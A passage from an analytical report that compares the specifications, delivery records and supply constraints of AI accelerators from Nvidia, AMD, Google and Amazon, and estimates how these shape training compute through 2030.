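| In place of 14,800 GB200s that use MaxLPS | 3,000 | 101,000 |

For a developer who trains in BF16, replacing GB200s with Rubins adds little compute, and possibly almost none. Replacing H100s makes more sense. In FP8, either replacement adds a lot of compute.

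At GTC 2025, Jensen Huang argued for replacing Hopper with Blackwell, saying that once Blackwell shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, agrees that Blackwell delivers far more inference per megawatt, but objects that Huang ignores the price of the new equipment.

The cost of electricity alone is a weak reason to retire an H100. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) cites an estimate that Microsoft pays about $100 per megawatt-hour, so an H100's 2.2 kW costs 22 cents an hour. It also cites an analysis that the value of a GPU's computing time falls 70 to 80 percent in two years. If an H100 first earned a hypothetical $2 an hour, it would earn about 50 cents after two years, still about twice the cost of its electricity. At the same rate of decline, it would earn about 12 cents after four years, and switching it off would save money. An operator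 with no spare power would replace it sooner, because a Rubin could earn far more from the same power supply.

Replacing H100s with Rubin racks can also mean installing liquid cooling, which the new racks need and many H100 halls lack. Nvidia advises owners of existing sites to check their cooling, network and floor space before adding racks. If an operator moves its H100s to another site with spare power, the world's supply of compute grows by the full computing capacity of the Rubins.

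## The roadmaps of AMD, Google and Amazon

Nvidia accounts for about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so the supply of training compute in 2030 also depends on its competitors. The largest in the United States are AMD, Google and Amazon. As with Rubin, the peak speed of AMD's and Amazon's newest chips has grown much faster in FP8 than in BF16.

### AMD: many small dies and more memory

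AMD sells accelerators to cloud companies and AI laboratories, as Nvidia does.

| Per package | MI300X | MI355X | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | December 2023 | June 2025 | July 2026 |
| TSMC process | 5 and 6 nm | 3 and 6 nm | 2 and 3 nm |
| BF16, dense (PFLOP/s) | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| FP8, dense (PFLOP/s) | 2.6 | 5 | 20.1 |
| FP4, dense (PFLOP/s) | none | 10 | 40.3 |
| Memory | 192 GB | 288 GB | 432 GB |
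| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 5.3 | 8 | 23.3 |
| Scale-up domain | 8 | 8 | 72 |

The MI455X figures are AMD's own. For the MI355X, Converge Digest's *AMD lays out full stack vision for AI infrastructure* gives 5 PFLOP/s in FP16, 10 in FP8 and 20 in FP4. These appear to be peak rates with sparsity, so the table lists half of each.

The MI455X is twice as fast as the MI355X in BF16 and four times as fast in shorter formats. TensorWave's *Built for AI Factories* quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as saying that the new chip has 320 billion transistors, 70 percent more than its predecessor. As with Rubin, BF16 speed grew roughly in line with the transistor count, and only the shorter formats gained more. One MI455X equals about 5 H100s in BF16 and 10 in FP8, but only 2.5 in 8-bit integers, so an "8-bit" conversion has to specify whether it uses floating-point numbers or integers.

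AMD advertises the MI455X as 1.26 times as fast as Rubin in BF16 and 1.15 times as fast in FP8 and FP4. These ratios are fair because AMD compares dense speeds and uses Rubin's 35 PFLOP/s in FP4 rather than the 50 PFLOP/s that Nvidia quotes for inference.

The MI455X is also AMD's first accelerator for a rack-scale system, called Helios. AMD gives the rack's speed as 2,900 PFLOP/s in FP4 and 1,400 in FP8, which is 72 times the speed of one package. AMD advertises a tenfold performance increase over the MI355X. Peak FP4 speed per package rose only about fourfold, so most of the remaining gain would have to come from the larger scale-up domain, faster memory and software. An MI355X rack could hold up to 128 accelerators, according to Converge Digest, but only eight shared a scale-up domain.

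Nvidia builds each Rubin package around two dies near the reticle limit. AMD divides the MI455X into 12 smaller dies, called chiplets, which average 27 billion transistors each, compared with 168 billion for a Rubin compute die. Smaller dies have higher yields. At a defect density that leaves 46 percent of reticle-size dies without a defect, about 84 percent of 200 mm² dies have none. AMD can also reserve its most advanced process for the chiplets that benefit most from it.

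The disadvantage is that AMD has more pieces to join, and one failed connection can ruin the whole package. If each of 12 chiplets had a 99 percent chance of surviving assembly, 89 percent of packages would work.

The MI455X has 50% more memory than Rubin, so a model fits on fewer accelerators and each one can generate more texts at once during reinforcement learning. It also has about 20% more memory bandwidth, since AMD raised its figure from 19.6 to 23.3 TB/s while Nvidia lowered its own. But each MI455X uses 12 stacks of HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, while Rubin uses eight. AMD therefore gets 1.7 PFLOP/s of FP8 compute from each stack, compared with Nvidia's 2.2.

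At CES in January 2026, AMD said the MI500 series would follow in 2027 with a new architecture, a 2 nm process and HBM4E. It promised up to 1,000 times the AI performance of the MI300X. This can't refer to the peak speed of one package, because the MI455X at FP4 is only about 15 times as fast as the MI300X at FP8, and the MI500 would need to be about 65 times as fast as the MI455X.

### Google: thousands of chips in one domain

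Google designs its tensor processing units (TPUs) with partners such as Broadcom. It uses them for its own models, rents them to cloud customers and has begun to sell them.

| Per package | v5p | Trillium (v6e) | Ironwood (TPU7x) | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense (PFLOP/s) | 0.46 | 0.92 | 2.3 | Not given | Not given |
| 8-bit, dense (PFLOP/s) | 0.92 | 1.8 | 4.6 | Not given | Not given |
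| FP4, dense (PFLOP/s) | none | none | none | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| Memory | 95 GB | 32 GB | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.8 | 1.6 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| TSMC process | Not given | Not given | 3 nm | 2 nm, unconfirmed | 2 nm, unconfirmed |
| Scale-up domain | 8,960 | 256 | 9,216 | 9,600 | About 1,000 |

Most figures for the first three chips come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. For v5p and Trillium, it lists the same speed in FP8 as in BF16, and Google's *Ironwood* notes that v5p only emulates FP8. The 8-bit speeds in the table for these two chips come from StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU*. They are twice the FP8 speeds and probably apply to integers. In 8-bit arithmetic, Ironwood is therefore 2.5 times as fast as Trillium if the training method can use integers, and 5 times as fast if it can't.

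Google's eighth generation of TPUs has separate chips for training (8t) and inference (8i). Vahdat claims in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the 8t has nearly three times Ironwood's performance per pod, Google's name for the full scale-up domain. A pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips reaches 121,000 PFLOP/s, 2.8 times Ironwood's 42,500. But the 8t figure is in FP4 and the Ironwood figure is in FP8. If the 8t is half as fast in FP8 as in FP4, as is usual, each chip does 6.3 PFLOP/s in FP8 and is only about 1.4 times as fast as an Ironwood chip. ServeTheHome (2026) adds that some steps in training don't work in FP4.

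Google connects its training chips in a three-dimensional torus. Each chip links to its six neighbors in a grid, and links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side. The chips forward messages for one another, so the torus needs none of the electronic switch chips that Nvidia's racks use. This saves silicon, since a Rubin rack has one large switch chip for every two accelerators. The torus also connects enough chips to train very large models. Training the 10-trillion-parameter model in Nvidia's Rubin projection would fill 14 GB200 racks but only a tenth of an Ironwood pod.

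The drawback of a torus is that messages may have to cross many links. If 9,216 chips form a grid of 16 by 24 by 24, a message between the two most distant chips crosses 32 links (half of each side, added together). In an NVL72 rack, every message passes through a single switch. A torus works best when chips mainly exchange data with their neighbors, as they can in tensor and pipeline parallelism. Expert parallelism is harder on a torus because tokens may go to any chip in the group. On the 8i, Google replaced the torus with a network called Boardfly, which cuts the longest route from 16 links to seven, according to NAND Research.

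The long routes don't seem to have slowed Google's training much. On DeepSeek-V3 in the November MLPerf round, Ironwood trailed the GB300 by about as much as you'd expect from their peak 8-bit speeds.

Optical switches connect sections of the torus and let Google change its shape. When a chip fails, Google can replace it with a spare from elsewhere in the pod and resume from the last saved copy of the model, but an NVL72 rack needs its own spares. Google aims for its 8t systems to spend over 97 percent of their time on useful work.

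Google announced the 8t and 8i in April 2026 and promised general availability by the end of the year. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* still listed both as "coming soon". Two variants will follow in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026). The 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, and the 8i Max has two 8i chips in one package. Like Rubin Ultra, the 8i Max doubles the speed per package without adding compute per die.

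CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun production shipments of the 8i, and that its chief executive, Hock Tan, called the chip comparable to or better than Rubin. The 8i has less than a third of Rubin's dense FP4 speed and less than half its memory bandwidth, so he can't have meant peak speed. The 8i can also train models, but Google designed it for inference. That matters for the share of TPUs available for training, since Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* reports that Anthropic plans to deploy 5 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027 and another 10 in 2028.

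### Amazon: low cost before peak speed

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, rents out its Trainium accelerators alongside Nvidia's.

| Per package | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (targets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | December 2024 | December 2025 | Second half of 2027 |
| TSMC process | 5 nm | 3 nm | Not given |
| BF16, dense (PFLOP/s) | 0.67 | 0.67 | Not given |
| FP8, dense (PFLOP/s) | 1.3 | 2.5 | At least 7.6 |
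| FP4, dense (PFLOP/s) | none | 2.5 | About 25 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.9 | 4.9 | About 25 |
| Scale-up domain | 64 | 144 | Not given |

AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) reports that Trainium3 has 1.5 times the memory and 1.7 times the memory bandwidth of Trainium2. BF16 speed didn't improve, so developers who train in BF16 gain only the extra memory, the higher bandwidth and the larger domain.

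AWS calls a complete scale-up system an UltraServer. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) claims that the new system has up to 4.4 times the compute of the previous one. The number of chips rose from 64 to 144, a factor of 2.25, so the claim implies up to almost twice the compute per chip.

The 144 Trainium3s together reach 362 PFLOP/s in FP8, almost exactly as much as the 72 accelerators in a GB300 rack. Each Trainium3 has roughly half the FP8 speed and half the memory capacity of a B300. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*, it has four memory stacks, while the B300 has eight.

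Amazon competes mainly on price. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, report that Trainium3 delivers more inference per dollar than the GB300 on SemiAnalysis' own benchmark. They expect that when Amazon begins selling the chips to outside customers in 2027, it will undercut competitors who charge large markups. A lower markup makes training cheaper but doesn't get more operations from a wafer, so if wafers or memory are scarce, Amazon's pricing affects who can afford compute without increasing the total supply.

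Amazon is also keeping its Nvidia chips. In *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, Haranas (2026) quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, on plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years.

AWS has announced its performance targets for Trainium4 as multiples of Trainium3's performance. The first targets, which Converge Digest reported in December 2025, were at least six times the FP4 speed, three times the FP8 speed and four times the bandwidth. A year later, AWS raised the FP4 target to ten times and the bandwidth target to five times, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026). The table applies the newest multiples to a single chip, as HeadTopics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* does, but the table's FP8 figure still uses the 2025 target.

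The FP4 multiple overstates the improvement because Trainium3 is no faster in FP4 than in FP8. A factor of two in the original sixfold gain came from making FP4 twice as fast as FP8, as it has been on Nvidia's chips since Blackwell. If the same ratio holds under the new target, Trainium4 would be five times as fast as Trainium3 in FP8, at about 12.6 PFLOP/s, but still slower than Rubin.

### Shared wafers, packaging and memory

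All three companies compete with Nvidia for the advanced logic, CoWoS and HBM capacity that Epoch AI tracks. According to Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (2026), AMD packages the MI455X with CoWoS-L. Nvidia uses the same type of packaging for Blackwell and Rubin. Broadcom says it has secured the wafers, substrates and memory it needs to meet its sales targets for 2027 and 2028. With total output fixed, that leaves less for other chip designers.

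Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?* reports that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects TPU shipments of 8 to 9 million in 2027 and 16 to 18 million in 2029. If suppliers can't expand to meet this demand, more TPUs mean fewer accelerators of other kinds. A large forecast for one maker therefore shouldn't simply be added to the world total.

A shift in market share then changes world compute only to the extent that one chip gets more useful work from the scarce input:

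change in compute = share of input moved × (new chip's compute per unit ÷ old chip's compute per unit − 1)

The formula assumes that the whole supply first went to the old chip. Multiplying each chip's peak speed by its utilization adds utilization to the formula. The table compares the chips by memory, which was scarce in 2026, and lists the operations per byte each needs to reach its FP8 peak.

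| | BF16 per GB (trillion FLOP/s) | FP8 per GB (trillion FLOP/s) | FP8 break-even (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 9 | 17 | 630 |
| Rubin | 14 | 61 | 910 |
| MI455X | 12 | 47 | 860 |
| Ironwood | 12 | 24 | 630 |
| Trainium3 | 5 | 17 | 510 |

If all HBM went into Rubins, moving a tenth of it to Ironwood would reduce world compute by about 6 percent in FP8 and 1 percent in BF16. If it all went into B300s instead, the same move would raise world compute by about 4 percent in both formats. Utilization could narrow the gap with Rubin. Ironwood and Trainium3 need fewer operations per byte to reach their peaks, so they should get closer to them than Rubin does when memory bandwidth is the limit, as it often is in reinforcement learning.

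The comparison per logic wafer is less certain because it depends on die areas. Ironwood has two compute chiplets on TSMC's N3P process, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Before yield loss, a wafer of Ironwoods would match a wafer of Rubins in BF16 if each chiplet measured about 530 mm², but in FP8 only if each measured about 260 mm².

Some designs do use different inputs. AMD's MI455X contains both 2 nm and 3 nm dies, so it competes with Rubin for only part of its silicon. Amazon's new inference chip, Trainium3SR, has no HBM and stores data in fast memory on the logic die, which takes up more wafer area. When HBM limits accelerator production and logic wafers are available, such a chip adds inference capacity without displacing other accelerators, and may free some of them for training.

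### The jump in TPU shipments in 2026

Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as fast. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) puts the third-quarter total at roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

By these totals, second-quarter shipments came to about 485,000 TPUs and 1 million H100-equivalents, an average of 2.1 per chip. Ironwood is worth 2.3 and Trillium about 0.9, so roughly four Ironwoods to one Trillium would produce that average. The third-quarter average was 2.5, which is higher than Ironwood's value. If the estimate is accurate, some of the chips must have been from the eighth generation, which fits Broadcom's report that it had begun shipping the 8i.

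The average chip became faster, but its compute per gigabyte of memory probably rose little or not at all. This estimate assumes that the new chips are half as fast in FP8 as in FP4. If third-quarter shipments were 80 percent Ironwood and 20 percent TPU 8t, memory per chip would have risen about 1.2-fold from the second quarter, matching the gain in speed. If the new chips were all 8i, they would have had to make up about three quarters of shipments to reach the average of 2.5. Memory per chip would then have risen 1.6-fold, and compute per gigabyte would have fallen by about a quarter. A share that large seems unlikely in the 8i's first quarter of production.

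The estimates aren't precise enough to choose between these mixes. Epoch AI says most of its 90 percent ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two. An average of 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip instead of 2.5 would fit a quarter in which Broadcom shipped almost only Ironwoods.

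## Whether past accelerators arrived on time and to specification

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon have announced chips for 2027 and 2028, but how much these add to the supply of training compute depends on when they ship and how fast they run. Past announcements give some idea of how far to trust the new ones. Of seven recent accelerators, only the GB200 missed a promised date by more than about a month. Peak speeds hardly changed between announcement and delivery, but Nvidia and AMD revised memory bandwidth substantially, mostly upward.

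### Four dates for each chip

A designer announces a chip and promises a date for it, then ships the first production units (not counting the samples customers receive earlier for testing), and later sells enough to affect the world's supply of compute. Designers rarely publish unit numbers, so the scorecard uses revenue as a proxy for volume and counts a quarter as high-volume if the chip brings in at least $1 billion.

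Nvidia's phrase "full production" is a poor guide to these dates. Nvidia used it for Rubin in January 2026, but ServeTheHome pointed out that the hardware was not yet shipping. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*, the first samples went out in late February. Production shipments followed in the quarter that began in late July.

| | Announced | Promised | First production shipments | First large quarter | Months late |
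|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | March 2022 | July–September 2022 | By October 2022 | November 2022–January 2023, probably | 0–1 |
| GB200 | March 2024 | "Later this year", then May–July 2024 | November 2024 | November 2024–January 2025 | 0 on the first promise, 3–6 on the second |
| B300 | March 2025 | Second half of 2025 | May–July 2025 | August–October 2025 at the latest | 0 |
| Rubin | March 2025 | Second half of 2026 | August–October 2026 | August–October 2026 | 0 |
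| AMD MI300X | June 2023 | October–December 2023 | December 2023 | April–June 2024 | 0 |
| AMD MI455X | June 2025 | Second half of 2026 | July 2026 (launch) | Too recent | 0, by launch date |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2024 | Late 2025 | December 2025 (in AWS's cloud) | No figure for this chip | 0 |

Nvidia's financial quarters end late in January, April, July and October, so its entries give approximate months.

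The H100 was on time or a few weeks late, but Nvidia's own eight-accelerator H100 server, which used an Intel processor that was also late, slipped from the third quarter of 2022 to early 2023. Nvidia said the H100 already earned much more than its predecessor, the A100, in the quarter to January 2023. The surge in demand came two quarters later, when Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled to $10.3 billion.

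The B300 had the smoothest start, probably because it differs so little from the B200. Nvidia (2025) reported data-center revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter to 26 October 2025. According to AllMind's transcript, *Q3 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*, the GB300 had by then overtaken the GB200 and brought in about two thirds of Blackwell revenue. Even if Blackwell made up only half of data-center revenue, the GB300 would have earned about $17 billion that quarter.

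AMD's MI300X arrived on time but took about half a year to reach $1 billion in quarterly sales. Its successor, the MI455X, is harder to judge. AMD launched the Helios rack in July, within the target of the second half of 2026 that Hashrate Index lists, but the launch doesn't show how many racks AMD has shipped.

### Blackwell's delay

When Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, it said only that products would be available later that year. In May, Jensen Huang told investors that production shipments would start in the quarter ending in July and grow in the quarter ending in October, and that customers would have Blackwell data centers running by the following quarter.

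In August, Nvidia disclosed that it had changed the chip's photomask to improve production yield, and moved the start of volume production to the quarter beginning in November. Huang later said that the chips had worked but that a design flaw, which was entirely Nvidia's fault, had kept the yield low. The start of production shipments therefore moved by two quarters, although the delay was a little over three months when measured from the end of July, the last date that fitted the May schedule.

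Volume recovered quickly. Nvidia had forecast several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025 and reported $11 billion. The mask change would have made little difference to a forecast of total supply over 2025. The later trouble with GB200 racks was a bigger problem for training, since Patel and Nishball found that nobody had completed a large training run on them by August 2025, about nine months after the first production shipments.

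### Rubin's first quarter

At GTC 2025, Nvidia promised Rubin systems for the second half of 2026, as Wccftech reported at the time. Huang repeated the date that autumn. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* reports that he expected mass production in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

Rubin then brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, called this the fastest product ramp in the company's history, almost the same words Nvidia had used for Blackwell's first $11 billion in revenue.

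Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, nearly twice the $11 billion Blackwell brought in during its own first quarter. But Rubin made up 19 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that quarter, while Blackwell had made up 31 percent of $35.6 billion. Most of the accelerators Nvidia sold in Rubin's first quarter were therefore still Blackwells.

Rubin seems to have added to Blackwell sales rather than replaced them. Nvidia's data-center revenue rose by about $19 billion from the previous quarter, almost exactly what Rubin brought in, so revenue from everything else barely changed. This is consistent with the two being made on separate production lines, provided there was enough memory and packaging for both. But the revenue figures include CPUs and network equipment, and prices may have changed, so they are weak evidence about the number of accelerators sold.

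Customers also put Rubin into use faster than Blackwell. Nvidia says that the largest cloud companies took about a month to bring Rubin systems into production, half the time they took for the GB200's generation. Thunder Compute's *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (2026) dates CoreWeave's first customer to 30 September and general availability at Oracle to 27 October. No cloud company yet rents Rubins on demand, and the first capacity went to AI developers such as OpenAI under long contracts.

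Early production also made Nvidia less profitable. Observer (2026) reports a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter and a forecast of 71 to 72 percent for the next, as Rubin shipments grow. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia was absorbing higher component costs to honor prices it had already agreed. A company's announced dates are more credible if it can afford to absorb such costs.

### Promised and delivered specifications

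The next table compares the first detailed figures that each designer published with its latest ones.

| | Peak speed | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | −1% | +12% | No change |
| B200 (in GB200) | No change | No change | −3% |
| B300 (in GB300) | No change | No change | No change |
| Rubin (in the NVL72 rack) | +5% | +48% | No change |
| AMD MI300X | No early figure | +2% | No change |
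| AMD MI455X | +1% | +19% | No change |
| Amazon Trainium3 | +10% | No early figure | No early figure |

The peak speeds are in FP8 for the H100 and Rubin and in FP4 for the B200, B300 and MI455X. Whether a system delivers its promised performance can depend on the number format. Amazon promised that a full Trainium3 system would have four times the performance of the previous one. It later claimed up to 4.4 times the compute, but that holds only in FP8. In BF16 the gain is 2.25-fold.

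Nvidia's Rubin figures are similarly ambiguous. *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* (Tom's Hardware, March 2025) described the rack's promised 3,600 PFLOP/s in FP4 as dense. Nvidia now labels the same number sparse and gives a dense speed of 2,520 PFLOP/s, which looks like a 30 percent shortfall.

The description was probably wrong from the start. In March 2025 Nvidia also promised 1,200 PFLOP/s of FP8 per rack, and a rack that runs twice as fast in FP4 would reach 2,400 PFLOP/s of dense FP4. Six months later, SemiAnalysis gave 33.3 PFLOP/s of dense FP4 per package, which also comes to 2,400 for a rack of 72. By that measure, Nvidia delivered 5 percent more dense FP4 than it had promised. It exceeded its FP8 figure by the same margin, as the rack now reaches 1,260 PFLOP/s.

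Peak speed may be the easiest specification to meet. The designer fixes the arithmetic circuits long before production, except for how many faulty blocks to switch off, and can often reach the intended clock speed by allowing the chip more power. If the unofficial report of a higher power rating for Rubin is correct, the chip may have kept its peak speed partly by sacrificing compute per watt. Memory bandwidth also depends on other companies' chips, and links between accelerators depend on connectors and cables.

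### How Rubin's memory bandwidth changed

Nvidia has published or disclosed four different figures for Rubin's memory bandwidth. They correspond to different pin speeds, the rate at which each data connection on a memory stack carries bits. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 of these connections, so:

bandwidth = stacks × 2,048 × pin speed ÷ 8

The HBM4 standard, which the industry body JEDEC published in April 2025, specifies up to 8 gigabits a second (Gb/s) per pin. That gives about 2 TB/s per stack, or 16.4 TB/s for Rubin's eight stacks.

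| Figure current from | Bandwidth per Rubin (TB/s) | Pin speed needed (Gb/s) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (GTC) | 13 | 6.3 |
| September 2025 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| January 2026 (CES) | 22 | 10.7 |
| September 2026 | 19.2 | 9.4 |

The first figure was well within the standard. Nvidia then asked memory makers for much more, mainly because of competition. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) points out that AMD's MI455X was then due to have 19.6 TB/s. AMD could reach that more easily because the MI455X uses 12 stacks. Even at its present 23.3 TB/s, it needs only 7.6 Gb/s per pin, which is below the JEDEC limit. Nvidia uses eight stacks, so it could match the MI455X only by running each stack faster than the standard allows.

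There were early signs that 22 TB/s was too ambitious. TrendForce, a market-research firm, warned in September 2025 that Nvidia might abandon the upgrade or offer different versions of the product if supply fell short. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues reported that memory makers were struggling to meet the requirement and expected the first shipments to have closer to 20 TB/s. For a time, Nvidia's *DGX Rubin NVL8* listed 160 TB/s for eight accelerators, or 20 each, while its page for the nearly identical HGX server listed 176 TB/s, or 22 each.

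Nvidia made the cut without announcing it. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that archived copies of the product page indicate the change came between 1 and 11 September. News sites noticed only in late October, when IT之家's *英伟达下调 Rubin GPU 系统 HBM 与 NVLink 带宽，网络带宽提升* compared Nvidia's documents with copies from June. Anyone who relied on news reports was therefore using a figure 15 percent too high for at least six weeks.

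Rubin has 48 percent more bandwidth than Nvidia announced in March 2025 but 13 percent less than it announced in January 2026, so whether Nvidia kept its promise depends on which announcement is used. Nvidia fell short of the January figure even though it was announced much closer to delivery, so a later specification isn't always more reliable. Nvidia had marked the earlier figures as preliminary, and ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* describes the new ones as final.

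### Why a lower requirement lets more memory pass

Memory stacks from the same production line differ slightly in how fast they can run without errors. Makers test each one, and a stack fails if even one of its 2,048 connections is too slow. A stack that fails at 10.7 Gb/s may pass at 9.4 Gb/s.

In a hypothetical example, the highest reliable speeds of finished stacks follow a bell curve with an average of 10.5 Gb/s and a standard deviation of 1 Gb/s. About 40 percent of the stacks reach 10.75 Gb/s, and 87 percent reach 9.375 Gb/s, so lowering the required speed by 13 percent yields 2.2 times as many usable stacks. If memory is the scarce input, Nvidia can build 2.2 times as many accelerators, each with the same peak FLOP/s. The real distribution isn't public, and the gain is probably smaller if memory makers can sell slower stacks to other customers.

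The reports support this explanation, though Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. In February 2026, DonanımHaber's *Nvidia, Vera Rubin GPU'lar için beklentileri düşürdü* relayed a claim that Nvidia might not get enough HBM4 if it kept its speed requirement. IT之家 also expects the lower speed requirement to raise output. Samsung began shipping 11.7 Gb/s HBM4 that month, according to TechRadar, so the difficulty was probably getting enough fast memory.

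Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* gives somewhat higher pin speeds and says that Nvidia lowered its requirement from 11.7 to 9.6 Gb/s. Nvidia may ask suppliers for memory that can run slightly faster than it will in the finished chip, to leave a margin for error.

The cut to Rubin's memory bandwidth may even have increased the supply of training compute. Lower bandwidth slows only the steps that memory limits, while additional accelerators add capacity for every kind of work. A forecast that lowers Rubin's speed to match the new specification but leaves the number of chips unchanged could therefore be too pessimistic.

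### NVLink and the eight-accelerator server

Nvidia also lowered Rubin's NVLink bandwidth in September, from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per accelerator, counting both directions. Analysts cited by Hardwareluxx blame signal integrity, meaning that the receiving chip could not reliably read bits after they passed through the connectors and wiring. They say Nvidia had to reduce the signal's frequency from 56 to 47 GHz. This 16 percent reduction is close to the 17 percent cut in bandwidth, which is consistent with their explanation.

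The new NVLink speed is below what Nvidia originally promised, unlike the new memory bandwidth. Nvidia announced 260 TB/s for the whole rack at GTC 2025 and now lists 216 TB/s. Nvidia's page update improved one specification, the listed speed of the network between racks, which rose 12.5 percent, from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s per accelerator.

The rack's peak compute did not change. Before the cut, the server maker Gigabyte listed 2,520 PFLOP/s of dense NVFP4, 1,260 of FP8 and 288 of BF16, the same figures NVIDIA lists now.

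Buyers of the smaller Rubin server lost more.

| Eight Rubins (HGX Rubin NVL8) | June 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, dense (PFLOP/s) | 280 | 270 | −4% |
| FP8, dense (PFLOP/s) | 140 | 130 | −7% |
| Memory (TB) | 2.3 | 2.0 | −13% |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 176 | 130 | −26% |
| NVLink (TB/s) | 28.8 | 24 | −17% |

The FP8 loss may be only 4 percent, because half of 270 is 135 and Nvidia seems to have rounded down.

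TechRadar suggests two explanations for the memory. Nvidia could be using eight smaller, slower stacks per accelerator, or disabling one of the eight, as it did with the sixth stack position on the H100. The capacity fits the second explanation better. Seven stacks of 36 GB hold 252 GB, or 2.0 TB across eight accelerators. At the rack version's pin speed, the eight accelerators would supply 134 TB/s, close to the 130 TB/s that Nvidia lists. Disabling a stack would let Nvidia sell packages with one faulty stack instead of scrapping them.

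Eight-accelerator servers also fell short of the advertised memory in the previous generation. NVIDIA's HGX page lists 2.1 TB of memory for eight B300s, although eight times the advertised 288 GB is 2.3 TB. A forecaster who knows only a chip's headline specification will tend to overestimate the versions sold outside the large racks.

### How much the record can support

The scorecard shows that some parts of a roadmap are more reliable than others. Per-chip peak FLOP/s in a stated number format has been accurate to within about 5 percent, so a forecaster can use it almost unadjusted once a designer has published detailed figures. Bandwidth needs a much wider margin, perhaps 20 percent either way in the last year before delivery and more before that. A forecaster can reasonably allow for a delay of one or two quarters in first shipments. Volume is harder to judge, since Rubin and the GB200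 earned billions of dollars in their first quarter of production shipments, while the MI300X took two quarters longer to earn $1 billion.

These dates look better than they should because the promises are vague. "Second half of 2026" covers six months, so Nvidia could have planned Rubin for July, shipped it in December and still kept its promise. Blackwell's delay is visible only because Huang gave investors a more exact schedule in May 2024, without which the GB200 would count as on time.

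Seven chips are also a small sample. If every new accelerator had a 35 percent chance of slipping by more than six months, all seven would still avoid such a delay about 5 percent of the time (0.65⁷), so the record can't rule out a risk almost that high. Four of the seven come from Nvidia, and TSMC made all seven, so their schedules are not independent. A serious problem at TSMC or at one of the three memory makers could delay several designers at once.

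The choice of chips makes the record look better still, because all seven at least launched. Intel planned an accelerator called Falcon Shores for 2025 and decided in January of that year not to sell it. Microsoft's Maia chip slipped from 2025 to 2026, a delay of at least six months, according to press reports. Nvidia removed the Rubin CPX from its roadmap within a year of announcing it. A list of every announced accelerator would include more long delays and some chips that never arrived.

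Most of the promises were also short-term. Nvidia announced the H100 and GB200 seven or eight months before shipping them, and the B300 a few months before. AMD and Amazon gave about a year's notice for the MI455X and Trainium3. Rubin is the only chip here with detailed specifications published more than 15 months ahead, and its bandwidth changed three times in that period. Rubin Ultra will be a second test, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* suggests that its memory may already be changing. None of the seven tests a promise made four years ahead, the gap between 2026 and 2030.

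## Changes to the chips planned for 2027 and 2028

Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia plans for 2027, may be a much smaller chip than the one Jensen Huang presented at GTC in March 2026. That version had four compute dies and 1 TB of memory in each package, and the planned Kyber rack was to hold 144 packages. Analysts and journalists have since reported that Nvidia will put only two dies in each package, may include as little as 192 GB of memory, and won't ship the Kyber rack until 2028. These changes would make each package much less powerful but have far less effect on the total supply of training compute.

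### The reports and Nvidia's replies

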